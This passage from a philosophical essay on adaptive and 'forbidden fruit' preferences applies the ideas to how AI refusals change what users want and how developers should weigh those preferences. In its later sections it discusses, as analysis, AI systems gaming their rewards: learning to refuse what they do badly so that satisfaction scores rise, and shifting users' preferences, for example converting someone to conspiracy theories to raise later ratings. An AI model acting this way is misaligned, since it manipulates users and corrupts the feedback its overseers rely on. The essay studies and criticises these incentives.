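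Colburn treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for a preference to be autonomous, but leaves open whether it is sufficient. Elster's anticonformist gives some reason to doubt that it is. A pupil might know and admit that she would want any book her school banned. She hides nothing from herself, but the school's bans still determine what she wants to read.

### The option or the freedom

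Whether the school really controls that pupil depends on whether she wants the novel itself or the freedom to read it. If she wants the freedom, any banned book would do, and she should be satisfied once the headteacher lifts the ban, even if she never opens the book. If she wants the novel, she needs a copy, and she should be content to read it in secret while the ban is still in force.

One could test whether a student wants a banned book or objects to the ban by giving her a choice. Either she gets a copy and the ban stays, or the ban is lifted but the library has lost its only copy. If she prefers to have the ban lifted, she cares about who decides what she may read. She probably cared about that before the school banned anything, so the ban need not have changed her deeper preferences, only given her an occasion to act on them.

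Enoch notes that if the fox gives up on the grapes because he learns that he could reach them only by an exhausting climb, his preference isn't adaptive in any interesting sense. He still likes grapes, but getting them takes more effort than they are worth to him. A ban can alter an option in a similar way. Once a school bans a novel, reading it is also an act of disobedience, so someone who values standing up to the school has a reason to read it that she didn't have before.

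On this view, open defiance is a fairly sensible response to a changed situation. She values the novel more because it is banned, but the extra value comes from the act of reading it rather than from the prose, and should disappear once reading it is no longer disobedient. If she still craves the novel after the ban ends, as some German pupils apparently did with their records, her stated reason can no longer fully explain the craving.

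### Can the defence of adaptation be extended?

Some philosophers defend adaptive preferences against Elster. According to Breakey, Donald Bruckner holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it if she examined it. In Bruckner's view, she need not have acquired the preference autonomously, as long as she could keep it autonomously.

Breakey supports the idea with the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she is free of them and still loves the game. If someone forbade her to play, she would suffer a real loss, however badly her parents had behaved.

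This part of the defence applies equally to forbidden fruit. A woman might start reading a banned novelist at fifteen purely out of spite and still be rereading him at forty, long after her school and its rules have stopped mattering to her. If she looks back, laughs at her motives and keeps the books, it is hard to see why the origin of her taste should count against it.

Breakey defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which a person gives up a desire because she finds that it is unlikely to be satisfied and is making her unhappy. This differs from sour grapes because she concludes only that she would do better not to want the thing, whereas the fox concludes that the grapes aren't worth having. Breakey thinks that much of the criticism of adaptive preferences is about something else. In Nussbaum's example, Vasanti thought of her husband's abuse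 as painful and bad but as part of a woman's lot, so she was resigned to it but never came to prefer it.

He defends Hellenistic adaptation on grounds of happiness, value and autonomy. The argument from happiness is that an unattainable desire brings disappointment, anxiety about things one can't control, the discomfort of wanting and conflict with one's other desires. Each of these counts against forbidden fruit, which adds a desire where the chance of satisfying it is poor. An exception might be a restriction that people could still defeat. If the extra desire helps them do so, their frustration will have been worthwhile.

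Breakey uses happiness to strengthen Bruckner's test. He argues that because nearly everyone wants to be happy, we should presume that people would endorse a preference they formed in pursuit of their own happiness, unless they had misjudged their situation. This presumption does not apply to forbidden fruit. To endorse a craving that makes her miserable, a person needs another goal, such as independence, that she cares about enough to accept the misery.

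The argument from value carries over better. Breakey suggests that when people give up a lot for a pursuit that achieves little, they start to ask what is really worthwhile. A ban can raise the same question. A pupil who had never thought about the novel may wonder why the school objects to it. She may decide after some reflection that the book matters, but there is a danger that she will think about the ban instead of the book.

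Breakey cites the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who taught that whoever can give or withhold what you want is your master. People who want only what they themselves control can't be ruled this way. By that reasoning, wanting forbidden fruit is close to slavery, because a censor can both arouse the desire and refuse to satisfy it. A rebel would answer that the Stoic has avoided conflict by giving up whatever the master wanted to take. The Stoic keeps control of his desires, while the rebel has a chance of regaining control of her options.

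### Does it matter who took the grapes?

Enoch thinks a preference is not less autonomous just because it is adaptive, though he thinks such preferences are often irrational in one respect. If someone offers you money to believe that the number of stars is even, you have a reason to hold the belief but no evidence that it is true. The fox is in a similar position, because going off the grapes will make him feel better, but that is not evidence about the grapes. Enoch argues that this is a fault in the fox's reasoning, but the preference may still be as much the fox's own as any other.

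On his account, a preference is less autonomous if an injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way, even if she endorses it. This explains his verdict on the woman who goes hungry, whose community routinely wrongs her and has shaped her wishes in doing so. No one has wronged the fox, who simply can't reach the grapes. But if the fox had been entitled to them, and Aesop had put them out of reach because he needed a story, the same change of heart would not be autonomous.

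The words "in the appropriate way" matter because an injustice can lead to a preference that may still be the person's own. Enoch considers a man whose kidnapper locks him up for years in a room with a piano, and who still loves playing it after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice and led to his taste for the piano, but the fact that it was unjust had little to do with this, so his taste may be fully his own. Enoch admits that he has no precise rule for separating such cases from the others. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, depending on how serious the injustice was and how large a part it played.

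One consequence is that two foxes could have the same thoughts and feelings but differ in autonomy because only one of them owned the grapes. No rating scale could detect this difference, so a psychologist who wanted to know whether a preference was autonomous would have to examine the legal or moral status of the restriction as well as ask people how they felt.

Enoch doesn't discuss defiance, and his condition gives a strange result there. A driver might want to use his phone more because of a justified ban, and a reader might want a novel more because of an unjust one. No injustice shaped the driver's extra desire, so it meets the condition. An injustice did shape the reader's, and not by accident as with the piano, because she is reacting to the injustice itself. Taken literally, the condition makes her desire less her own than his, which looks backwards. Enoch compares people with unjustly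 shaped preferences to pawns in someone else's game, but that comparison doesn't seem to fit the reader, because the censor wanted her to lose interest in the book.

Suppose a man's parents cruelly denied him all sweets, and at forty he still can't walk past a sweet shop without going in. His parents hardly wanted this, yet his craving seems to be something they did to him. If injustice counted only when it pushed people's preferences in the direction that suits the wrongdoer, the reader's preference would qualify as the reader's own, but so would this man's craving, which makes the rule too lenient.

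Enoch's account already contains a better solution. He allows people to make a preference their own by endorsing it later, perhaps only after they have understood what was wrong with its origin. The reader who wants the novel because she knows the ban is unjust meets that requirement from the start, while the man outside the sweet shop does not, at least until he decides that he is glad to love sweets. So Enoch's condition and Colburn's both favour people who know why they want what they want. The two conditions give different results in other cases, because an unjust ban can be entirely open, and a just one can still leave a driver convinced, for no reason he could admit, that his phone calls are very important.

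### The verdicts

Of the four tests, freedom from covert influence seems the most useful for forbidden fruit. Independence rules out every case, including sensible ones; the ban on reversals depends on where an option started; and endorsement can be too easy to obtain. But applying Colburn's test requires knowing people's reasons, and most of the experiments recorded only how much people wanted something. Researchers could ask participants why they ranked a missing record higher than before. Someone who praised the music might have been covertly influenced, unlike someone who said that nobody should take away her choice.

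The table gives the verdicts, with Enoch's condition added in the last row.

| A preference passes if | Sour grapes | Sweet lemons | Forbidden fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't depend on opportunities (Elster) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The restriction reverses no strict preference (Elster, as Mongin reports) | Fails if the barred option drops below another | Fails if the remaining option climbs above another | Passes if the barred option was already the favourite; fails if it overtakes another |
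| The person endorses it, or would on reflection (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Often passes | Often passes | Depends on whether she approves of her defiance |
| No covert influence explains it (Colburn) | Fails if it rests on a groundless low opinion of the option; may pass if the desire just fades | Fails if it rests on a groundless high opinion; may pass otherwise | Passes if she can say "because you forbade it" and still want it; fails if she credits the option with merits on no other ground |
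| No injustice towards the person shaped it (Enoch) | Passes if the obstacle is natural or the restriction just | The same | The same, but may also pass after an unjust restriction if she knowingly makes the desire her own |

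## What weight these preferences deserve from an AI that restricts choice

A chatbot's developer has to decide what the chatbot should refuse before philosophers agree on which preferences are a person's own. The refusals change what some users want, and the developer then relies on users' preferences to decide whether the chatbot should keep refusing. Elster's fox illustrates the problem with this approach. He disparages the grapes he can't reach, so a utilitarian could keep them from him with no apparent loss of welfare.

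In an essay version of *Sour grapes*, Elster argues that this is a problem for every kind of utilitarianism, whether it judges acts or rules and whether it totals or averages welfare. Holton's preface to *Sour grapes* distinguishes two faults in the theory. The first is that it can fail to guide action, because if people's preferences adapted without limit, any action would satisfy them, and their satisfaction could not be a reason to choose one action over another. The second is that its answer seems intuitively wrong for desires like the fox's.

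### When granting a wish removes it

Forbidden fruit creates the reverse problem. A fox who never cared much about grapes may think of little else once a farmer fences off the vine. Because the fence caused his longing, he may lose interest as soon as it is gone. A utilitarian who used the strength of that longing to estimate how much he would gain from removing the fence would then overestimate the benefit.

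He might even enjoy the grapes less than he would have before. In *Lusting while loathing* (2010), people who failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who won it, but were also more likely to trade it away if they later got it. In a second experiment, disappointment again made people choose more eagerly and evaluate more harshly. *Love Denied* reports four studies of consumers who suddenly lost the chance to have something emotionally significant. Reactance made them want it more, while sadness made them detach from it and like it less. They became less inclined to recommend it and more inclined to look for it on the grey market.

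Missing out on a prize differs from being refused something, and winners may offer less for a prize simply because they already have one. It is harder to explain in the same way why winners are more willing to keep it. If AI refusals have a similar effect, a developer that restores a feature after an outcry could find that the users who demanded it barely use it.

A utilitarian could answer that enjoyment doesn't matter. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied if and only if the thing preferred comes about, whatever the person feels or knows. Giving the second fox his grapes would then satisfy a strong preference even if he left them on the ground. But this view makes it too easy to create value. A farmer who fenced off a vine, waited for the foxes to become desperate and then opened the gate would have done more good than a neighbour who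 never built a fence, as long as the wait wasn't too unpleasant.

The extra desire may still deserve some weight. The fox may mainly want his freedom back, just as a pupil may want a book ban lifted more than she wants the book. If so, his longing is poor evidence about the grapes themselves.

### What an assistant's data would show

Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant to identify wild mushrooms from photographs, which she rates 5 out of 10, and to get advice on growing mushrooms at home, which she rates 6. The developer then makes the assistant refuse to identify wild mushrooms. The table shows some ways her ratings might change and what the developer might infer.

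| Her reaction | Identifying (refused) | Growing (available) | What the developer might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5 | 6 | She slightly prefers growing |
| Forbidden fruit | 7 | 6 | From her requests: she prefers identifying |
| Sweet lemons | 5 | 8 | From her satisfaction scores: the refusal was good for her |
| Sour grapes | 3 | 6 | From her lack of requests: the refusal costs her little |

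Methods that learn preferences from choices often assume that the bigger the gap between two options, the more often a person picks the better one. In a standard version, she picks the better one about 73% of the time when the gap is one point. In the forbidden fruit example, about 27 of every 100 requests would therefore concern wild mushrooms before the refusal, and about 73 would afterwards. A system that learned only from the later requests would get her order of preference backwards.

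This matters if the developer has room for only one feature and replaces the growing advice with identification. Call her original rating of identification *a*, her rating of growing *b*, and the extra desire that the refusal caused *r*. Let *k* be the share of that extra desire that survives once identification is available again. Identification is then really worth *a* + *kr* to her, and the swap benefits her only if

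*a* + *kr* > *b*.

With these numbers, she gains only if 5 + 2*k* exceeds 6, so more than half of the extra desire has to survive. If reactance ends with the restriction, *k* is 0 and she has exchanged a 6 for a 5. The reactance of the German pupils that outlasted the restriction on their records suggests that *k* can be above 0, but it can also fall below 0, as it seems to have done for the people who traded away their prizes.

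The number of requests can mislead a developer, because it can rise even if a user wants identification no more than before. An answer usually ends the matter, but after a refusal people reword the question and try again. If a user used to ask once a week and now makes two more attempts each time, her requests triple. A developer should therefore count the occasions on which people wanted something, not the messages they sent.

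If she comes to like growing mushrooms instead, her satisfaction score for that feature rises from 6 to 8. The score may be accurate, since she may truly enjoy it more, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the refusal improved the assistant. Even if identification had been her favourite feature, with a score of 7, her score for whatever she was using would have risen from 7 to 8 after she lost it, and the loss would have looked like an improvement. A system trained to raise such scores could learn to refuse whatever it does badly and let users adapt to what remains.

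Researchers have described this incentive more generally. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that recommender systems can gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that checking only whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences can't distinguish respecting their agency from successfully shaping what they want. Neither work is about refusals, but a refusal is one of the simplest ways to shape what people want, and a developer may shape preferences this way without meaning to.

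### Which rating should count?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to state the choice precisely. In the usual mathematical model of a learning system, each action leads from one state of the world to another, and a fixed reward function scores every step. In the paper's model, the person's "cognitive state" can also change, partly because of what the system does, and the same step can score differently under different cognitive states. Replacing growing advice with identification scores −1 by the woman's earlier ratings and +1 by her later ones. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no course of action is best by every set of ratings the person could come to have. More data about her ratings wouldn't help, because somebody has to decide which ratings have authority.

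One policy is to use her later rating, since she lives with the result and may have learned something since her first answer. If she openly says she wants identification because the developer took it away, her desire isn't the product of covert influence, and overriding it looks paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to order her fast food anyway. It isn't obvious that the assistant should follow her earlier request.

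But this policy gives a system credit for changes it caused. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one (−100), but it turns him into a believer who enjoys each later one (+100), so over a long enough period the highest-scoring plan is to convert him.

A refusal can raise total ratings in the same way. Suppose the woman rates each session with the assistant, and when everything is available she uses the growing advice and gives the session a 6. The system could instead refuse to identify her mushrooms in one session, which annoys her and gets a 4, then give in and get a 7 in every later session. Both plans total 18 points after three sessions, but after four the refusal leads 25 to 24. This works only if her extra desire for identification lasts and adds to her enjoyment. If she goes back to rating identification at 5, the refusal never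 makes up the points it lost.

Shortening a system's planning horizon would remove this incentive but could leave others. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which raises a user's engagement now but damages her trust later, so only a system with a short horizon has an incentive to use it. The companion app that hinted it had one more thing to say may be a similar case, since it held people's attention immediately but might have tired them within a week.

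The earlier rating avoids the problem of credit, because she gave it before the refusal could affect it. But people also change their minds for good reasons. A friend may have been teaching her about fungi, and she would have rated identification at 7 anyway. Carroll and colleagues call the danger of holding people to their earlier preferences "reward lock-in". They illustrate it with a therapy chatbot that learns early on what a patient likes and keeps encouraging thought patterns that he would have come to question. The first rating may also have been an adaptation to some older restriction, just as the students in Beijing had lived with blocked news sites for years before Chen and Yang first surveyed them.

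A system that serves people's original preferences may still change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and then keep him there against his later wishes.

A better version of this policy would use the rating she would give today if nobody had refused her. The developer could estimate that from similar users who kept the feature. If their ratings rose from 5 to 5.5 over the same period, about 1.5 of her 2 extra points came from the refusal. This is close to an objective Carroll and colleagues call "natural shifts", which uses the preferences people would have had without the system. They point out that such preferences aren't always good, and that some systems,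 such as educational assistants, exist to improve on them.

The developer could also make identification available again and ask her a third time. This comes closest to measuring *k*, the surviving share of her extra desire, and it would reveal sour grapes and sweet lemons too. However, a trial that she knows will end in a month is itself a threat to take something away, and she might photograph far more mushrooms that month than she otherwise would. Her answer may also depend on the form of the question. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people's stated preferences depend on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or price them. Being asked at all may suggest that the decision is open, which on Laurin's account would revive her resistance.

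Restoring the whole feature may be dangerous, since a wrong identification can kill. The developer could instead restore a harmless part of it, such as identifying mushrooms in photographs that an expert has already labelled. That would show how much the user enjoys identifying mushrooms, but not how much she wants to know which ones to eat.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes of preference but may ignore others, and that telling the two apart requires understanding how the change came about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This approach deals well with changes that come from learning, but it leaves open what to do when somebody's informed preferences still change. In the mushroom case, the developer could tell the woman that the refusal may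 have made identification more tempting, and then ask her again. If she goes back to 5, the developer learns that she doesn't endorse the increase. If she stays at 7, she may stand by her defiance, or she may not believe the explanation.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which a system should act only in ways that all of a person's possible selves would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Swapping growing advice for identification fails because her earlier self objects. But restoring identification and keeping the growing advice passes, since both selves can then use the feature they like better. So the two ratings conflict mainly when the developer has to choose for her, and much less when it can add an option. (Alice is an exception, because she wanted fewer options.)

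The rule doesn't clearly cover refusals. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would happen if the system took no action, which they concede is hard to define in practice. Declining to answer moved the woman's rating from 5 to 7, even though it looks like inaction. When a developer withdraws a feature that people were using, the natural baseline is leaving it on, but there may be no natural baseline for a model that the developer never released.

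Of the three policies, reopening the option and asking again gives the most useful answer when that is safe. When it isn't, the next best is the earlier rating, corrected by comparison with users who kept the option. The later rating alone is a reason to reconsider the restriction, but it doesn't measure what lifting the restriction would achieve.

### Wording refusals and gates

Developers also have to decide how to refuse. Giving a true reason can legitimately change what people want. If the assistant explains that photographs often can't distinguish an edible mushroom from a deadly one, and the woman's rating of identification falls to 3, she has learned something, like the child who found out that the pond was deep. To check, the developer could give the same explanation to people who still have the feature. If their ratings fall as far as hers did, the explanation accounts for the drop,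 but if hers fell further, part of it may be sour grapes.

An alternative helps most if it serves the purpose behind the request. For someone with a basket of wild mushrooms on the kitchen table, the address of a local expert is a useful alternative, but advice on growing mushrooms at home is not. This fits Schumpe and Leander's advice to offer another way to the same goal. The assistant should also say that it is offering an alternative, or people may think they have received all the help there is.

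Notice means telling people about limits before they run into them. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends explaining to new users what a product can and can't do and how it may change. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people who customise social AI, suggests that telling users which features they can't alter may reduce their frustration. *SPEAR* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that tells a user her choice of airport applies only to the current booking. These are recommendations, not tests of reactance, but reactance theory supports them because people who never believed they had a freedom can't feel they have lost it.

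By the same reasoning, a company could abuse notice by stating in its terms of service that any feature may disappear at any time. This might reduce protest against every later withdrawal, however harmful. Notice of a particular change is more useful to users because it lets them save their conversations or finish a project. It also gives them time to organise against the change, which the company may see as a disadvantage.

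An appeal procedure may also increase complaints, because it shows people that the restriction could still be lifted. If complaints double in the month after a developer introduces appeals, the rule may be no worse than before. Appeals are still worth having because they reveal mistakes, such as refusing to answer a professional mycologist who can check the assistant's answer herself. But if nobody reads the appeals, the procedure raises people's hopes, and perhaps strengthens their desire, without correcting any mistakes.

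A doctor who says "you should not drink more than the safe limit" arouses more reactance than one who says "you should drink within the safe limit", although both allow the same amount of drinking. People also see the prohibition as less fair and reasonable. An assistant that is only giving advice can use the milder phrasing, such as "have an expert check anything you plan to eat". An assistant that is refusing something shouldn't phrase the refusal as a suggestion, because the user wouldn't know whether she could still have what she asked for.

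### When nobody complains

A refusal can sound final or provisional. Imagine that 1,000 people lose the mushroom feature. Of the 500 who read that it has gone for good, 20 complain, while 80 of the 500 who read that the decision is under review do. Both groups have lost the same feature, so the 60 extra complaints came from the wording. A manager who saw only these figures might wrongly think that the permanent removal did a quarter as much harm.

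Laurin's account predicts a difference in this direction, but her experiments concerned laws that people read about, so we don't know how large the difference would be for a chatbot.

There is a case for treating the lack of complaints as a sign that people are content. People who have stopped wanting a feature aren't upset by its absence, and if the final wording spares 60 people some frustration, it may reduce the harm.

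When people decide that an option they have lost was never any good, this reduces only part of the harm. They still lose whatever they would have done with the option, and they may not feel that loss. For example, if an AI stops identifying mushrooms, a forager who has decided that its identifications were never any good will not complain when she throws away a basket of excellent chanterelles. She may also have concluded that all such tools are useless and stopped looking for a better one.

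*Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes the corresponding problem for measuring freedom. A man would rather be a doctor than a farmer, but a new government closes the medical schools, and he comes to prefer farming. One way to compare his freedom before and after the closure is to count how many of his favourite options are open to him. While he prefers medicine, the count falls from one to zero when the schools close. Once he prefers farming, the count is one both before and after the closure, so he seems to have recovered his freedom merely by changing his mind.

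The same count can also go wrong in the other direction. If he had always preferred farming, closing the medical schools would not have changed his freedom by this measure. If the closure then made him long to be a doctor, the measure would show a loss, although the government had done nothing further.

Costella's solution is to value options partly because people can reject them. A man who farms when he could have been a doctor expresses something about what he cares for that he could not express if farming were his only choice. This explains why a restriction can be a loss to people who would never have used the barred option. The argument applies better to careers than to mushroom photographs, since few people express much about themselves by not using a feature, but it might apply to someone who prefers to learn from field guides and takes pride in doing without the assistant.

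Users' silence can also perpetuate itself. *SPEAR* makes the general point that when users repeatedly accept a system's defaults, they reinforce those defaults without showing that they are still appropriate. A developer that hears no complaints may extend the refusal to plants and insects. New users don't miss a feature they never had, and after a year hardly any users know what it was worth.

The 80 complaints don't prove harm either, because some may come from a desire that the review itself has sustained. Developers therefore need evidence that doesn't depend on how users feel about the barred option. For the mushroom feature, they could find out how many people in each group got a reliable identification some other way, and how many ate something they shouldn't have. They could also ask people who still have the feature what it does for them.

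### False finality and artificial scarcity

If telling people that a restriction is permanent keeps them quiet, a company has a motive to say so even when it isn't true. Suppose the developer announces that identification has gone for good, but plans to review the decision in March. Users who believe the announcement may talk themselves out of wanting the feature, leaving little demand for it by the time of the review.

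This is manipulation even if it makes everyone feel better. The announcement gives people a false belief about which options they might have in order to change what they want. In many cases it would also count as covert influence in Colburn's sense. A user who decided that identification is worthless only because she can't have it could hardly keep that opinion after learning why the company called the removal permanent. If her interest has faded instead, it may not return when she learns the truth, but she has still lost the chance to object when objecting could have made a difference.

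The trick probably also works less well after a reversal. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days of removing it, and users who remember that have good reason to treat the next removal as negotiable. A company that has reversed one "permanent" decision will find it harder to persuade people that another is permanent, even when it is and believing so would spare them some false hope.

Artificial scarcity works in the other direction. A company with enough computing power for everybody might announce that it is admitting only 500 people this month. Applicants may feel that their freedom is under threat, or they may take the limit as a sign that the product is good. Either way, they want the product more because of something false. If they resemble the people who missed out on a prize, they may also pay more for access and then be quicker to give it up.

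Scarcity isn't manipulative just because it makes people keener. If the company has computers for only 500 users and says so, it has told the truth, even though the waiting list may be just as long. A deliberate limit isn't always manipulative either. Collectors know that an artist could print more than fifty copies of an engraving, and they still value its rarity. They know exactly where their desire came from and still have it, so it passes Colburn's test.

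Some true statements fall in between, because a company makes them mainly for their effect. It may have only 500 places and could easily add more, but it keeps the limit because the queue is good publicity. Or it may remove something permanently and repeat the word "permanent" in every message because it has noticed that complaints fall when it does. One can ask whether the effect would survive if the company explained its reasons. Applicants can accept "We can't serve more than 500 people yet" and remain interested, but not "We could serve you all, but we thought you'd want it more this way."

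### Restrictions that don't depend on what users want

Some restrictions are justified no matter what users come to want. *Preferences* (1998), a collection of philosophical essays, opens with a quotation to the effect that wants, however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice. A stalker who asks an assistant for a woman's address doesn't gain a better claim to it by becoming desperate when refused. The assistant should refuse whether his rating of it rises from 5 to 7 or falls to 3.

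Someone who accepts this might go further and defend falsely telling people that a refusal is final. If the refusal is right, and people lose interest when told that nobody will ever answer such questions, the lie protects the woman without harming any legitimate interest. Provisional wording could do harm by keeping the stalker's hopes up and sending him to look elsewhere.

The argument for lying is strongest when the danger is serious and nothing else would work, but a lie is rarely the only thing that would work. A developer that never intends to give out private addresses can say so truthfully, and its refusal is then as final as any lie could make it. A developer is tempted to lie when it isn't sure it will keep the restriction, which is also when it most needs to hear from people who think the restriction is a mistake. It would also be telling the same lie to everyone who asks, including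 the woman's sister, who has lost touch with her and whom the developer might have directed to a tracing service.

How much weight users' preferences deserve depends on what the restriction is for. When it protects other people, users' preferences matter little to whether the AI should refuse, but they still matter to how it refuses and what it offers instead. When a company withdraws a feature to save money, no third party needs protecting, so the feature's value to users should count for a great deal, provided the company measures that value in a way the withdrawal hasn't distorted.

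The mushroom feature is a harder case because the person at risk is mostly the user herself. An adult may reasonably accept some danger for a hobby she loves, so it matters whether she would rate identification at 5 or 7 when thinking clearly. But she can accept only a danger she knows about, and the people who share her meal haven't agreed to any risk.
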